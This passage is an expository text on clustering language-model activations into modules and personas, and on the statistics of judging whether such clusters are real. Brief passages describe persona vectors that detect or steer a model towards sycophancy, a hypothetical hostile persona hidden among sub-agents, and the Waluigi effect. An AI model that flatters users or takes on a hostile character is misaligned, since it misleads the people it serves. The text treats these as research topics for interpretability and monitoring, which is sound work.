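# Clustering neural network activations to find modules and personas

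## What gets clustered, and what would count as a module or a persona

Clustering sorts objects into groups by similarity, without labels that define the groups in advance. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use it to look for structure that nobody designed. They cluster a network's neurons, the directions along which its internal states vary, the inputs it processes or the characters a language model plays, and they often describe the resulting groups as modules, sub-populations or personas. Statistical summaries of this kind are older than today's networks. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to a small network to follow how its internal state changed as it read sentences word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

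Many clustering algorithms return groups whatever the data look like, so calling those groups modules or personas requires other evidence. Even groups that differ measurably may have no natural boundaries between them. Describing modules or personas as separate usually presupposes such boundaries, which are much harder to establish than measurable differences.

### Activations, units and features

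A neural network processes an input by computing a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A unit is a single neuron or channel, and its value depends on the input.

Most of the networks studied are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately, and most studies that cluster units use the neurons in these layers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the residual stream as a space organised around meaningful directions, or features, where how far a token's vector extends along a direction reflects how salient that feature is at that moment.

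Single units are poor building blocks for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the superposition hypothesis, under which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time. These directions come from a dictionary that may hold far more of them than the layer has units, and each one is called an SAE feature.

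SAE features depend on researchers' choices even before anyone clusters them. The dictionary varies with the text used to train the autoencoder, which reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a 16-million-feature dictionary into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats such autoencoders as replacement networks, which researchers interpret as a proxy for the model itself.

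### Personas, persona vectors and role vectors

A persona is a character with recognisable traits that a language model expresses. The default persona in commercial chatbots is the Assistant, which developers instil after first training the model to predict text. Beckmann and Butlin use the word more narrowly, for a stable and reidentifiable profile of dispositions that a reader can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. In their usage, a model that plays Charles Darwin on request has taken on a role but may not have a Darwin persona.

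Researchers turn characters into vectors in two ways. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find a direction for one trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait, prompt it again to show the opposite, and take the difference between the average activations. The second kind of vector, a role vector, is a model's average activation while it plays one assigned role. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues made role vectors for 275 roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses, then discarded those that a second model rated as showing too little of the role.

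### Four things to cluster, and one small matrix

A module is a group of units or features that are more closely tied to one another than to the rest and that have a separable function. Units are the most direct thing to cluster, and a group of units that are active together is a candidate module. So is a group of SAE features that have similar directions or often occur together. Clustering inputs yields groups of sentences or images that the network represents similarly, which are subsets of the data rather than parts of the network. When researchers cluster role vectors, each point represents a whole character.

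Role vectors are averages, so the variation within each role is lost before clustering starts. The points also depend on which roles were listed. Lu and colleagues drew up their list with the help of a language model. An empty stretch between two groups of roles may therefore mean that the list left out the roles that would fall there.

The difference between clustering inputs and clustering units is easiest to see in a small table of activations. The numbers here are invented.

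| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 3 + 4?" | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| "3 + 4 is 7." | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| "Where is the cat?" | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| "The cat is asleep." | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Clustering the rows groups inputs that produce similar activations. The two arithmetic sentences are about 4.4 apart in straight-line distance, as are the two cat sentences, while each arithmetic sentence is more than 11 from each cat sentence. The rows therefore form two clusters, one for arithmetic and one for cats.

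Clustering the columns shows which units behave alike. Units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.96, while units 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1. Unit 4 has zero correlation with all the others. It is high for questions and low for statements, a distinction that does not show up in the row groups. The number of groups depends on how we choose to treat opposite behaviour. If it counts as related, unit 3 joins units 1 and 2 and there are two groups; otherwise unit 3 stands alone and there are three. NeuroX, a software library for analysing neurons, treats opposite behaviour as related by default, because two oppositely correlated neurons may represent the same knowledge.

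Some methods partition rows and columns at once. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) search for modules that each pair a set of neurons with a set of text samples. They look for high activation within each module and module sizes that do not differ too much. To keep the problem manageable, they require every neuron and every sample to belong to exactly one non-empty module. These constraints guarantee a full set of modules for any network, so evidence of modularity would have to come from the modules' quality rather than their existence.

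### The steps of an analysis

A researcher first picks a layer and the tokens to record. Lu and colleagues took the middle layer and only the tokens of the model's response. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used the last token of each prompt, where the model makes its next prediction. The choice of tokens can change what the activations represent. In a small experiment on one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin held the model close to its Assistant character while it wrote its replies. Its activations on the user's words were nearly identical to those in an unrestrained run, which suggests that the direction that tracks the model's character on its own tokens tracks the user on the user's tokens. Averaging over the whole transcript would therefore mix information about the model with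 information about the user.

The next step is pooling, which reduces many tokens to one vector. Yu and colleagues put each neuron on a common scale and averaged the absolute values of its activations over all the tokens in a sample. A strong activation on one token in a hundred barely changes this average. NeuroX skips pooling and uses a matrix with one row per token.

The researcher then needs a measure of distance. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance depends on scale. In the small table, multiplying unit 4 by ten regroups the rows into questions and statements, although the network has learned nothing new. Converting each column to z-scores (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) restores the grouping by topic. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Correlation distance does the same after subtracting each vector's mean. Shilov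 and colleagues use co-occurrence instead of geometric distance. They list the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prompt, count how often two neurons appear together on these lists, and link the pair when the count is far above what their separate frequencies predict.

The final choices are the algorithm and the setting that determines the number of groups. Yu and colleagues report results for 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. NeuroX cuts at a distance of 0.5 by default. Shilov and colleagues ran their search at six resolutions and pooled the results because they think no single resolution suits every mechanism.

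### How the algorithms form groups

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, though the result can depend on where the centres started. The method tends to produce compact clusters, and it divides the points into k clusters whether or not they form separate groups.

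Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with each object in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. Average linkage, which NeuroX uses, defines the distance between two groups as the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group. Ward's method instead chooses the merge that least increases the spread within groups. The merges form a tree, which is cut at a chosen height, and each branch below the cut is a cluster. A lower cut gives more, smaller clusters.

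HDBSCAN searches for dense regions. It measures the distance from each point to its m-th nearest neighbour and uses it to push points in sparse regions further from everything else. It then builds a tree from the adjusted distances, discards branches smaller than a minimum cluster size, and keeps the branches that persist over the widest range of densities. Points outside those branches count as noise. Of the four methods, HDBSCAN best fits the idea of groups with sparse surroundings. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, although m and the minimum cluster size both influence that number.

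Spectral clustering starts with a graph that links similar objects. It computes a few eigenvectors from the graph's matrix of links and uses them as new coordinates, which place tightly linked objects close together. It then usually runs k-means on those coordinates. This can separate shapes that plain k-means can't, such as a ring around a ball, but the researcher still sets k, the number of clusters. Shilov and colleagues also work on a graph, using the Leiden algorithm, which moves nodes between communities to improve a score. Their resolution parameter sets how dense the links inside a community must be, so raising it splits the graph more finely.

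Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions along which data vary, without sorting the points into groups. It subtracts the mean, finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In the small table, the first component contrasts units 1 and 2 with unit 3. It corresponds to the topic and accounts for 89 per cent of the variance. The second component is unit 4, which accounts for 10 per cent. Researchers use PCA to draw a map of the data or to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, as Yu and colleagues did for the standard algorithms they compared with their own. Lu and colleagues call the main directions along which their role vectors differ "persona space". If a few components account for most of the variance, the data vary little in other directions, but they don't necessarily form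 clusters. Points spread evenly over a flat disc, for example, have two main directions and no clusters.

### What a claim of discreteness needs

Suppose a thousand inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With k set to 2, k-means cuts the line at the middle and returns groups with means of 0.25 and 0.75. These groups will differ on any statistical test, and rerunning k-means will reproduce them. Yet two inputs just either side of the cut are closer to each other than to almost all the members of their own groups. With k set to 3, k-means instead cuts the line at one third and two thirds.

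Discrete structure means groups with sparsely occupied regions between them, rather than a continuum that someone has divided. To claim it, a researcher should show that few points lie between the groups, in a sample broad enough to make the gap meaningful. The groups should also persist under other reasonable settings, such as a different number of clusters, distance measure, layer or pooling method. Rerunning the same method with the same settings is too weak a check, as the example of the line shows.

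A module also needs a separate function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, holds that a feature becomes scientifically useful only when its interpretation is paired with causal validation, and the same standard fits groups. Shilov and colleagues silence a community of neurons and measure how much the model's prediction changes. In a worked example, they compare this change with the effect of silencing the same number of random neurons. They also keep the community and silence the other MLP neurons in the same layers. Passing such tests is good evidence that the neurons function as a group, but it does not show that every neuron in the network belongs to exactly one such group. Communities found at different resolutions can overlap in both neurons and behaviour.

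Showing that a persona vector affects behavior also doesn't establish where a persona's boundaries lie. Adding such a vector to a model's activations (steering) can make the model more sycophantic, which shows that the vector has a causal effect on sycophancy. Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!* that this does not identify the boundaries of a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin count personas as discrete only if persona space contains regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving, with natural boundaries between them. They call these regions basins of attraction.

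*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025) moves quickly from a partition to a set of personas. It applies HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 15, to 7,104 observations from 47 sessions and reports "five primary persona clusters" as natural clustering. Each observation consists of three scores, not activations. One of the five clusters, a "neutral baseline" with about a quarter of the observations, is near the middle of the scale on all three scores. Successive observations within a session may also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to personas, and that alone can produce dense regions.

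### Why the boundaries matter

Sharkey and colleagues describe the first step in reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, and say the difficulty is carving it "at its joints". All the later steps depend on this division. If the groups are slices of a continuum, a description of what each one does may hold only for the clustering settings that produced that group.

Monitoring depends less on whether there are sharp boundaries between personas. Anthropic proposes persona vectors as a way to detect changes in a model's character during a conversation or over training, and a position along such a vector is informative even if character varies gradually. But if it does, the developer has to decide how much drift is too much, whereas with discrete personas an alarm could mark a switch from one to another.

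Discreteness matters most when counting AIs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that law will need to sort AI systems into discrete, persistent units with coherent goals, because a sanction on the wrong unit deters nothing, and that attempts to align a system's goals with human ones can also target the wrong unit. They propose a legal entity resembling a corporation, which does not rely on finding boundaries in activations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) discusses the problem of counting AI individuals that developers can clone or fork, and notes that counting computations instead would avoid the question of identity.

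Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea of counting minds by persona. On one view they defend as a live option, a conversation that drifts from the Assistant into another persona involves two minds in succession. On another, every conversation in which the same model occupies the same persona region belongs to one mind. Both counts need regions that are discrete and stable, or the total will depend on where researchers choose to draw the boundaries. Even with sharp boundaries, the number of characters might not equal the number of minds. Loi observes that the same character may occur in different candidate bearers, and that one bearer may persist through a change of character.

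## What mathematics says about clustering without known groups

The evenly filled line shows that k-means can return groups where there are none. Mathematicians and statisticians have found limits to how well a better algorithm can avoid this problem and how well a score computed afterwards can detect it. Most of these results apply to any set of points with distances between them, including neurons, inputs and role vectors.

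### Three reasonable properties that conflict

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have three properties that each look reasonable. A method here means a rule that takes the distances between all pairs of points and returns a partition, with every point in exactly one group. The properties are:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change the partition.
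- **Richness:** for every possible partition, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- **Consistency:** the partition stays the same if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart.

Three points, A, B and C, are enough to show the conflict. By richness, some distances make the method put each point in its own group. Suppose these are 4 between A and B, 5 between A and C, and 6 between B and C. Other distances, say 1, 10 and 10 in the same order, make it group A with B and leave C alone. Multiplying these by 6 gives 6, 60 and 60, and by scale invariance the method must still group A with B. But increasing the original distances of 4, 5 and 6 can also give 6, 60 and 60, and by consistency the method must then keep all three points apart, which contradicts grouping A with B.

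The argument works for any numbers and any set of two or more points. If a scale-invariant and consistent method ever leaves all the points separate, it must always do so.

Any two of the properties are compatible. Single linkage, the form of agglomerative clustering that compares groups by their closest members, loses a different property depending on when it stops merging. Stopping at a fixed number of groups gives up richness, and stopping at a fixed distance gives up scale invariance. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, an online exposition of the proof, shows that stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance keeps both of these but gives up consistency. Suppose three points, A, B and C, are all 1 apart, and the algorithm links any pair whose distance is at most half the largest. No pair is linked, so each point is its own group. If A and B move to a distance of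 2 from each other while C stays 1 from each, the cut-off rises to 1, C links to both, and all three points merge into one group.

The settings in the previous section involve the same tradeoff. Yu and colleagues fixed the number of modules, and NeuroX cuts at a fixed distance. A better algorithm could move these choices elsewhere, but it could not satisfy all three requirements.

### Scoring partitions instead of choosing one

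Kleinberg's theorem does not show that clusters are unreal, and its consistency axiom is a stronger demand than it seems. *Clustering Redemption* points out that if the points within one group move closer together unevenly, they may form two tight subgroups. It may then be more natural to split the group, but the axiom forbids this. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, give an example in which a change permitted by the axiom turns data with six good clusters into data that divide better into three.

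Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the axioms to quality measures, which score a partition. Consistency then requires only that tightening a partition's groups and moving them further apart does not lower its score, though another partition's score may rise by more. The three axioms are compatible in this form, and they add a fourth, that the score must not depend on the identity of individual points.

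Relative margin is one measure that satisfies all four. It is the average, over all points, of the distance to the nearest cluster centre divided by the distance to the second nearest, so lower is better. With centres at the group means, the evenly filled line scores about 0.29 when cut in half and about 0.32 when cut into thirds. Two clusters therefore score better than three, but one cluster has no score because it has no second centre.

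Another of their measures, weakest link, comes closer to measuring a gap. It divides the longest hop needed to travel between members of the same cluster by the shortest distance between clusters. On a line of evenly spaced points, these two lengths are equal, so the score is 1 however many pieces we cut the line into. A value well below 1 indicates empty space between the groups, though a single stray point in that space can raise the score enough to hide the gap.

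The quantity a clustering algorithm minimises is a poor substitute for such measures. Splitting a cluster can reduce the k-means sum of squares whether or not the split reflects real groups, so it is not a fair way to compare partitions with different numbers of clusters.

### One bell curve cut in two

A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a single peak and no gap. If we run k-means with k set to 2 on a very large sample from it, the best cut is at the mean, which leaves half the points on each side.

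The average of the upper half is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the average of the lower half is the same distance below zero. Since the overall mean is zero, the variance between the halves is the square of that distance, (2/π)σ². This is 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the total variance σ². The remaining 36 per cent lies within the halves.

Cutting a single normal distribution at its mean gives two halves whose means are 1.6σ apart, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole distribution. The standard deviation within each half is only 0.6σ, so the split would look like strong evidence for two groups. The difference between the halves accounts for 64 per cent of the variance, and for a uniform distribution cut the same way it accounts for 75 per cent. A share of variance therefore needs to be compared with a baseline from data without groups.

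### Why the usual test fails

The same arithmetic makes the t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, misleading here. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Twenty points drawn from one bell curve and split at the mean typically give a result near 6, and a thousand points give about 42. Researchers usually call anything beyond about 2 significant. But the test assumes that they chose the groups before seeing the values, and k-means guarantees a difference by putting the high values in one group and the low values in the other.

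Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 data sets, each with 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution. They used average linkage to form three clusters in each data set, then tested whether a randomly chosen pair of clusters differed in mean. Because all the points came from the same distribution, a valid test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard test gave far too many small p-values, which wrongly suggest that the clusters' true means differ. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same problem with k-means. They note that Seurat, a widely used package for analysing single cells, runs tests of this kind with a warning to interpret the p-values cautiously.

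Splitting the data does not solve the problem. Suppose we cluster half of the points from a bell curve, find a cut near the mean, and use it to sort the other half. The cut separates the new high values from the new low ones, so the group means again differ by about 1.6σ. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that labelled each new point by its three nearest neighbours. A researcher who assigns fresh prompts to the nearest activation cluster and then tests those same activations for a difference would make the same mistake.

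### Correcting for the choice of groups

Selective inference tests a hypothesis that someone chose by looking at the data. Gao and colleagues consider only data sets from which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. They ask what proportion of those would show a difference between the cluster means at least as large as the one observed if the true means were equal.

To make the calculation feasible, they hold the rest of the data fixed, move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres, and work out the distances at which the algorithm still finds both. In one illustration, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm finds both clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The corrected p-value is the probability of a distance of 4 or more divided by the probability of a distance of 2.8 or more. The standard test omits this division, which amounts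 to assuming that the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell. Ward's method divided them into groups of 64, 428 and 108. For every pair of groups, the standard p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the corrected values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. In a second sample with 200 cells of each of three types, the clusters closely matched the types, and all corrected p-values were below 10⁻²⁷.

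The corrected test can also miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters from the same species, the correction raised the p-value from 0.004 to 0.59, as it should. But three pairs of clusters from different species also had corrected p-values above 0.05, although a plot suggests large differences between them. The test has little power for these pairs because the observed distance between the clusters was close to the smallest at which the algorithm would still have found them.

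The basic method assumes independent observations with normally distributed noise of known variance. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) addresses the usual case, where researchers must estimate the variance. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the method to one variable at a time, so it could be used to test whether a particular neuron's mean activation differs between two clusters of inputs. Activations fit the independence and normality assumptions poorly, because tokens from the same text are not independent and most SAE features are zero most of the time.

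Even a perfect test of this kind would show only whether groups differ. Its model treats each observation as its own true mean plus noise. If inputs vary along a continuum and the noise is small, the corrected test should therefore find a difference between the two halves, even though no boundary separates them.

### Silhouettes and the gap statistic

The silhouette measures how much better a point fits its own cluster than the next best one. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. Values near 1 mean the point is much closer to its own cluster, 0 means it is on the border, and negative values mean it is closer to another cluster. Researchers average the values over all points and often choose the number of clusters that gives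 the highest average.

Like relative margin, the silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't be used to show that the data have no groups. The average silhouette is about 0.55 for the bell curve cut at its mean and about 0.63 for the evenly filled line cut in half. Both are above 0.5, the level that textbooks often treat as a sign of reasonable structure.

Silhouette scores can also lead researchers to reject real groups that aren't compact. Spectral clustering can separate a ball from a ring around it, but if the ball is small, a point on the ring is on average 1.27 ring radii from the rest of the ring and about one ring radius from the ball. The point's silhouette is therefore about −0.2, so the ring scores poorly even when the partition is correct.

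The gap statistic helps choose the number of clusters, k, by comparing the data with artificial points that have no groups, much as studies of network wiring compare real networks with shuffled ones. For each k, we compute W, the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres, for the real data and for several artificial sets drawn uniformly at random over the same range. The gap is the average of log W for the artificial sets minus log W for the real data. We usually choose the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for sampling error.

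This method can return one cluster. For a thousand points from a bell curve, the gap is about 1.25 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2, so the rule correctly finds a single group. Its weakness is the choice of artificial data. If the real points lie evenly around a circle and the artificial ones fill the enclosing square, then as k grows, W falls roughly as 1/k² on the circle but only as 1/k in the square. The gap therefore widens with more clusters, even though the circle has no breaks. Activations that follow a curve could produce the same false signal. The method can also miss a very small group, because separating it barely changes W.

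### Stability under resampling

A third approach is to check whether the clusters survive a change of sample. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) defines instability as the expected disagreement between partitions of two samples from the same source. In practice, researchers take many random subsamples, cluster each one, and compare the results on shared points. One common measure is the fraction of shared points whose labels still differ after the clusters are relabeled to match as well as possible. Researchers then choose the number of clusters, k, with the lowest average disagreement.

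Intuitively, the wrong k forces the algorithm to make arbitrary choices. If four equal clusters sit at the corners of a square, only k = 4 gives the same answer for every sample. With k = 2, the algorithm may cut horizontally in one sample and vertically in the next. With k = 5, it must split one of the four clusters, and which one depends on chance.

Subsamples that are too small can destroy real structure, while those that are almost the full data set agree simply because they share most of their points. Instability also tends to rise with k even when there are no clusters, so some researchers divide it by the instability measured on artificial data without clusters. Von Luxburg knew of no convincing study comparing the many versions of this method.

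A deeper problem is that the square is unusually symmetric. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that an algorithm that minimises some cost, such as k-means or some forms of spectral clustering, becomes stable as the sample grows if one partition has a lower cost than all genuinely different ones. That partition need not correspond to real groups. The evenly filled line has no real groups, but it has a single best partition for every k, so k-means is stable whether we ask for two clusters or twenty.

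In another of their examples, the points lie evenly on two separate stretches of a line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, so the natural number of clusters is two. With k set to 3, k-means must split one of the stretches. If both hold equally many points, splitting either one gives the same error, and the result is unstable, which fits the intuition. But if the right-hand stretch holds slightly more points, splitting it always gives a lower error in a large enough sample, so the result is stable even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

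Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* that k-means is stable when it has exactly one optimal solution and unstable when it has several. The shape of a single cloud can therefore determine whether k-means is stable. With k = 2, it is stable on an elongated cloud, because the best cut runs across the long axis, but unstable on a perfectly round one, because any line through the centre does equally well.

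Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the amount of data close to the boundaries of the best partition limits how unstable the clustering can be, so sparse boundaries favour stability. They also gave examples of stable clusterings whose boundaries are not sparse. Stability is therefore weak evidence of a natural boundary, though instability is a good reason to distrust a partition.

### Many sub-agents, one output

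Some claims about a model's parts are based on its behaviour rather than on measurements of its activations. These claims face a different problem, because many sets of parts can produce exactly the same behaviour.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a language model's next token. It combines agents through logarithmic pooling, using weights that sum to 1. For each outcome, we raise each agent's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results, then rescale these products to sum to 1 across all outcomes. Logarithmic pooling corresponds to adding scores before turning them into probabilities, as many networks do in their final layer.

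Lee and colleagues prove that replacing one agent with several sub-agents leaves the pooled distribution unchanged if the sub-agents' weights add up to the original agent's weight and pooling the sub-agents alone reproduces that agent. In the invented example below, an agent can answer a request, refuse it or ask a question. The two sub-agents in each pair have equal weights.

| | Answer | Refuse | Ask a question |
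|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Cautious sub-agent | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Curious sub-agent | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Eager sub-agent | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Reluctant sub-agent | 20% | 40% | 40% |

With equal weights, pooling means taking the square root of the product of the two members' probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling. This gives 0.44, 0.22 and 0.22 for the cautious and curious pair, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the eager and reluctant pair. Both rescale to 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If the original agent had a weight of 0.6 in a larger group, we could replace it with either pair, giving each member a weight of 0.3, and the group's output would not change. An observer who saw only the output could not tell whether the group contained the original agent or a pair, or which pair it was.

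Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can come from any number of distinct sub-agents, not just two. We can even fix some of the sub-agents in advance and choose others so that the combination still produces the original distribution. If someone suspects that a model contains a hostile persona and writes down the probabilities that persona would assign, they can always add two other sub-agents, with suitable weights, to match the model's observed output. The match is therefore no evidence that the persona exists.

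Conclusions about whether the parts cooperate also depend on how the system is divided. Lee and colleagues say that an agent benefits from joining a group if the group's output scores better than the agent's own output, as measured by the logarithm of the agent's probabilities. They prove that an agent can benefit while one of its sub-agents loses, so the same output might look like cooperation when the agent is treated as one part and like conflict when it is split into sub-agents.

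This point bears on Lee and colleagues' account of the Waluigi effect, in which training a model towards a benevolent character ("Luigi") makes an opposite character easier to elicit. They prove that, under certain conditions, increasing the weight of a benevolent component while keeping the output close to the original also increases the weight of an opposed one. The proof takes a set of components as given, and which ones count as opposed depends on that set. They caution that the components may not be interpretable or correspond to a persona or circuit inside a trained model.

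Their results concern one moment in a text. Observing many prompts would narrow the options if the same sub-agents were present throughout and only their weights changed, but several sets of sub-agents could still fit unless some prompts brought out one sub-agent almost alone. To choose between these sets, a researcher would need evidence from inside the network, for example that silencing one proposed component removes its contribution and leaves the others intact. Describing a model in terms of sub-agents may still help predict what it will do, but you can't tell from its output how many it has.

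## Measuring group structure by shares of variance

Researchers often have groups before they look at any activations, such as prompt topics, image classes or roles from a list. They can then measure how much of the variation in activations lies between those groups, without a clustering algorithm or a cut-off. Geneticists have used such measures for decades and have argued at length about what the results imply.

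### Splitting the variance in two

Take one measurement on many points, such as one neuron's activation on many prompts, and sort the points into groups. Let x be a point's value, m the overall mean and g the mean of the point's group. Then

x − m = (x − g) + (g − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. When we add these up over a group, the products cancel, because g − m is the same for every member and the deviations x − g sum to zero. Over all the points, this leaves

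total sum of squares = within-group sum of squares + between-group sum of squares

Suppose one group has the values 1 and 3 and another has 7 and 9. The overall mean is 5, so the total sum of squared distances from it is 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Each point is 1 away from its group's mean, so the within-group sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each group's mean is 3 away from the overall mean, and counting the squared distance once per point gives a between-group sum of 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36. Dividing the three sums by the number of points turns them into variances. With several measurements per point, we do this for each measurement and add up the results.

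The between-group share, which statisticians call eta squared, is the between-group sum divided by the total, here 36/40 or 90 per cent. Even if we assign N points to k groups at random, the expected share is above zero. It is (k − 1)/(N − 1), or 19 per cent for 100 points in 20 groups.

The intraclass correlation corrects for this. It treats the groups as a sample from a larger set and estimates how strongly two members of the same group would be correlated. Let B be the between-group sum divided by k − 1, and W the within-group sum divided by N − k. For groups of n points each, the intraclass correlation is (B − W)/(B + (n − 1)W). In the example, B is 36 and W is 2, so the intraclass correlation is 34/38, or 0.89.

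The Calinski-Harabasz ratio is B/W, or 18 in the example. Researchers often choose the number of clusters that gives the highest ratio. For a given between-group share, the ratio grows with the number of points, so it can't be used to compare data sets of different sizes.

Population geneticists measure group structure with the fixation index, F_ST. At many places in the genome, called loci, people carry different variants, called alleles. Let H_T be the chance that two copies of a locus drawn from the whole population differ, and H_S the average chance for two copies drawn from the same group. Then F_ST is (H_T − H_S)/H_T. If a locus has two alleles and we code them as 0 and 1, the variance is half the chance of a difference, so F_ST equals eta squared for that locus.

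Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's last-layer activations to shrink towards their class means if training continues after the network can label its training examples correctly. Researchers usually measure it by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between them, using only the directions in which the class means differ. The measure is the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ divided by the number of classes, where Σ_W and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within and between classes and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. It falls to zero when every class has shrunk to a point. A simpler version divides the total variance within classes by the total variance between them.

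### Many small differences

Suppose two equally large groups have 100 measurements on each member. Within each group, the measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The group means differ by 0.5 on each measurement, so each lies 0.25 from the overall mean. The between-group variance is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the total variance is 1.0625, so the between-group share is only 5.9 per cent.

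Yet the groups are easy to tell apart. If we add up each member's 100 values, the group means of this sum differ by 50, while its standard deviation within each group is 10, because independent variations partly cancel. A cut halfway between the means is 2.5 standard deviations from each, so it misclassifies about 0.6 per cent of the members, and no other classifier does better. The between-group share is 5.9 per cent however many measurements we use, but the lowest possible error is 40 per cent with one measurement, 21 per cent with ten and 11 per cent with 25.

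The other indices give very different impressions of the same two groups:

| Index | Value with 100 measurements |
|---|---|
| Between-group share (eta squared) | 5.9% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.11 |
| Calinski-Harabasz ratio, 1,000 points | roughly 60 |
| Calinski-Harabasz ratio, 10,000 points | roughly 600 |
| Within-group over between-group variance, all directions | 16 |
| The same ratio along the line joining the group means | 0.16 |

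The last two rows differ by a factor of 100 because the groups differ along only one direction out of 100. That direction, which is also the first principal component, accounts for 6.8 per cent of the total variance, but 86 per cent of the variance along it lies between the groups. There is also a gap between the groups along this direction, where the density of points halfway between the two centres is only about 9 per cent of the density at either centre, whereas on any single measurement the two groups merge into one hump.

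The low error depends on the measurements being independent within each group. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the best classifier would misclassify about 22 per cent of members, although the between-group share would still be 5.9 per cent. Neurons in the same layer often vary together, so counting them can greatly overstate how much information they provide about group membership.

### A high share without a gap

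The opposite case is a smooth gradient, such as the evenly filled line. Cutting the line in half puts 75 per cent of the variance between the halves, although there is no gap. Cutting it into k equal pieces puts a share of 1 − 1/k² between the pieces, which is 94 per cent for four pieces and 99 per cent for ten.

The Calinski-Harabasz ratio doesn't help here. For N points on this line, divided into k pieces, it is about (k + 1)(N − k). With 1,000 points, it rises from about 3,000 for two pieces to 4,000 for three and 10,900 for ten, so a researcher who uses it to choose the number of clusters will keep adding more.

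A continuum can closely imitate the two groups in the previous example. One such continuum is a single normally distributed cloud in 100 dimensions with the same total variance and the same correlations between measurements. The cloud is longest along the line that joined the two group means. Cutting it in half at the middle of that line gives a between-group share of 4.3 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for the two real groups. PCA would find the same directions with the same variances in both data sets. To tell them apart, we have to plot the points along the first component and see whether there are two peaks or one.

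### The dispute over human genetic variation

Geneticists have argued over both problems in research on human populations. In 1972, Richard Lewontin asked how much human genetic variation lies between the groups conventionally called races. He took published data on blood groups and other proteins and sorted populations into seven races, as *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022) describes. On average over 17 loci, 85.4 per cent of the diversity was within populations, 8.3 per cent between populations of the same race, and 6.3 per cent between races.

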